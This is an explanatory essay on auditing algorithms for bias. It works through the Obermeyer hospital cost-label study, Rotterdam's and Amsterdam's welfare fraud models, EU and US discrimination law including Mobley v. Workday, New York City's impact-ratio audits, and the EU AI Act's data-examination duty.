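An auditor who has a true label for everyone can still go wrong if the label measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial risk score that American hospitals use to find patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. A large hospital gave them the scores, the inputs, the quantity the algorithm predicts, and the later health records of 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme.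 The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The algorithm predicted medical costs for the following year, and did so about equally well for black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the cutoff for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and worse relations with the health system.

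An auditor who used costs as the true label would have found the score well calibrated. Error rates based on costs would have misled the auditor in the same way. Suppose two patients each have five chronic illnesses. Care for one costs $40,000 the next year, and care for the other, who has trouble getting to the hospital, costs $10,000. If the label is "high cost", leaving out the second patient counts as a correct decision, because her lack of treatment makes her look healthy.

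Demographic parity would have been even more misleading. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cutoff, which made them about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify, so an auditor might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. A test that changed patients' recorded race would also have missed the bias, because the algorithm never received race as an input. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with a second label, illness.

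The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data, identical except for the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The study's best-known figure, an increase in the black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

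Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had picked at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer, unnamed in the study, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

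### Constructed profiles in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of them a year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally included it in the source code of a page of charts. The labels were missing, so the journalists couldn't calculate error rates or precision.

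They could, however, run the model on anyone they liked. For each of the model's 315 inputs, they made copies of the training data that differed only in that input, for example one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman. Women's average score in the original data was 0.01 higher than men's. When only sex changed, the difference grew to almost 0.02, because women's other features had partly offset the penalty for being a woman. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor instead of good made people 2.2 times as likely to be flagged.

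The journalists also tested whole profiles. When they gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the high-risk cutoff, over five times the share when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man. This compares two extremes, since the journalists built the profiles from traits they already knew affected the score. It doesn't separate the effect of migration from those of parenthood, sex and money. Some of the altered records were also implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

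The audit also found that the training data included too few young people. Only 52 people in it were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age was the model's most important input, and young people got higher scores, but those scores were based on very little data about them.

Rotterdam accepted the findings. It said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests and had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands have poor literacy too.

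### Amsterdam's corrected model

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for a similar task, choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 inputs, none of which was a protected attribute. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records with the journalists. Instead, the journalists designed tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each group. They had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

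The first model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the rest. This almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants.

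Then the city used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The model also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely rose. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

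When base rates differ, the impossibility theorems rule out satisfying every metric at once, but a better model can still improve on all of them. Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it describes it as mathematically guaranteed, so that less bias by one definition always means more by another. The table implies that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation, according to the city's labels. A perfect model would flag exactly those people, which would reduce the gap in flags from 18 points to 13 with nobody wrongly flagged.

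### Which evidence answers which legal question

None of these audits could settle a legal case by itself, because the law asks different questions about the same disparity.

| Legal test | Main question | Useful audit evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (EU) and disparate treatment (US) | Did group membership lead to worse treatment? | Decisions after changing the attribute alone; the model's inputs and weights; records of why developers chose them |
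| Indirect discrimination (EU) and disparate impact (US) | Does a neutral practice disadvantage a group, and can the operator justify it? | Positivity rates; accuracy on a label that measures the real aim; results from alternative models |
| New York City's hiring law | What are the tool's impact ratios? | Selection rates by sex, race and their combinations |
| EU AI Act's data duty | Did the provider look for biases in the data and deal with them? | Representation of each group; checks on labels and proxies |

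Under EU law, an operator can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing misuse of student grants is a legitimate aim, but DUO also needed evidence that its three features identified misuse. The law allows direct discrimination only under specific exceptions. Rotterdam's model received sex as an input, and changing that input changed the scores, which is the kind of evidence needed for a claim of direct discrimination.

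Proxies make it harder to tell direct discrimination from indirect. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. But in a 2012 pensions case, the court treated a rule that disadvantaged part-time workers as indirect discrimination, even though more than 80% of Spain's part-time workers were women. A claimant can argue that a model's proxies are as closely tied to a group as pregnancy is to sex, and the operator can reply that they are more like part-time work. An auditor can help by measuring what share of the people with the proxy feature belong to the group.

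France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores recipients to decide whom to check. In October 2024, 15 organisations filed an application with the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, alleging both direct and indirect discrimination (Amnesty International, 2024, English text). La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the case now has 25 claimants and that the French ombudsperson's opinion of October 2025 supports the claim of discrimination. The claimants want the case referred to the EU's Court of Justice, and in January they expected a hearing in spring 2026.

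CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Minutes published by CNAF show that by November 2025 its ethics committee was discussing discriminatory bias in a new version, why some people were over-represented among high scores, and what to monitor after deployment. The agency published source code in January 2026. Code can show whether a score uses a protected attribute or a close proxy, but measuring an indirect effect also requires data about the people scored.

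### Disparate impact in the United States

American law similarly separates disparate treatment, which covers intentional discrimination and rules that explicitly use race or sex, from disparate impact, the theory behind the *Griggs* case. In a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, the claimant must show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

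Retraining the model is a natural way to find such an alternative. The hospital study, though not an employment case, illustrates the method. Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the black share of the highest-risk group. The 3% of patients the new model ranked highest accounted for 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, up from 10.5% under the old model, and 12.1% of all costs, down from 16.5%. Whether the new model is an adequate substitute depends on whether the programme exists to treat illness or to save money.

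Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing claims of this kind. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Private claimants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws.

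The leading private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday, which sells the software to employers, argues that it makes no hiring decisions. The court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could plausibly be an agent of the employers, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim.

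Courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring age claims based on disparate impact. Workday argued in January 2026 that they can't, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree. Those courts relied on the wording of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, whose disparate impact provision refers to how an employer classifies "his employees". Opponents argue that the same provision protects "any individual". A California district court accepted claims by applicants in 2017, but Workday contends that this ruling is no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, a later Supreme Court decision that ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The dispute doesn't affect race and sex claims, because Title VII explicitly names applicants. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves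 forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

The other dispute is statistical as well as legal. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November. In them, Workday opposed nationwide classes that could include millions of people and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored these people. It adds that the case concerns three features, which two companies built on different data and each customer configures for itself.

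Pooling applicants from many employers can mislead, as pooling departments can in the Berkeley admissions figures. Suppose one employer's tool recommends 50% of applicants and another's recommends 10%, regardless of age. If 800 younger and 200 older people apply to the first employer, and 200 younger and 800 older people apply to the second, the overall recommendation rate is 42% for younger applicants and 18% for older ones. An auditor can avoid this error by comparing applicants for the same job and then combining the results across jobs.

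That solution also helps the claimants, because it shows that a common analysis is possible across different employers and jobs. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Judge Lin allowed the collective after reasoning that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40. Her reasoning is persuasive if the tools work similarly for most customers, but Workday has the better argument if each customer's settings produce very different results.

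### New York City's impact ratio

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest rate:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}.$$

The audit must cover combinations of sex and race. This would catch a hiring tool with the same approval rates as the lender that looked fair by sex and by race while approving 10% of black women. The impact ratios for sex alone and race alone would all be 1. For the combinations, they would be:

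| Category | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 90% | 1.00 |
| White women | 54% | 0.60 |
| White men | 46% | 0.51 |
| Black women | 10% | 0.11 |

Everyone except black men falls below the four-fifths guideline. The ratio compares each category's rate with the highest one, so a small category with a very high rate can make all the others look disadvantaged. The city's rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which limits this problem but also excludes some of the people most at risk of being overlooked.

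When a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the shares of each category that score above the median. This can hide a large gap at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and 315 men and 185 women score above the median. The rates are 52.5% and 46.3%, so women's impact ratio is 0.88. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them are men, the rates are 6.7% and 2.5%, and the ratio is 0.38.

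The city's law requires a calculation but doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.38, though the published figure may be useful to someone bringing a disparate impact claim. The law also doesn't require evidence that the score predicts good work, so an employer that complies may have none to justify the gap.

### The AI Act's duty to examine data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data, before the system makes any decisions, for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act doesn't prescribe a metric or a tolerance. The examination could include a data bias profile or a simple count, like the one that found 52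 young people in Rotterdam's data.

An examination that only checks whether records are accurate might miss the fault in the hospital algorithm, because its cost records were accurate. But Article 10 also covers a provider's assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. An auditor can use that requirement to ask the provider to justify using cost as a measure of illness, or a past investigator's suspicion as a measure of rule-breaking.

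These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in 2028. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime.

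The amendment also made it easier to collect some of the evidence. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such restricted data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends the legal basis for this, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Holstege and colleagues had cited uncertainty about how the two laws fit together as a reason to develop methods that don't need the data.

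They also list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit risk profiling like DUO's. That reading is doubtful, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A points table with three features probably isn't AI in this sense. So a provider could avoid the duty to examine data by using a simpler system, but it would still be liable for indirect discrimination, which is what the Dutch minister apologised for.
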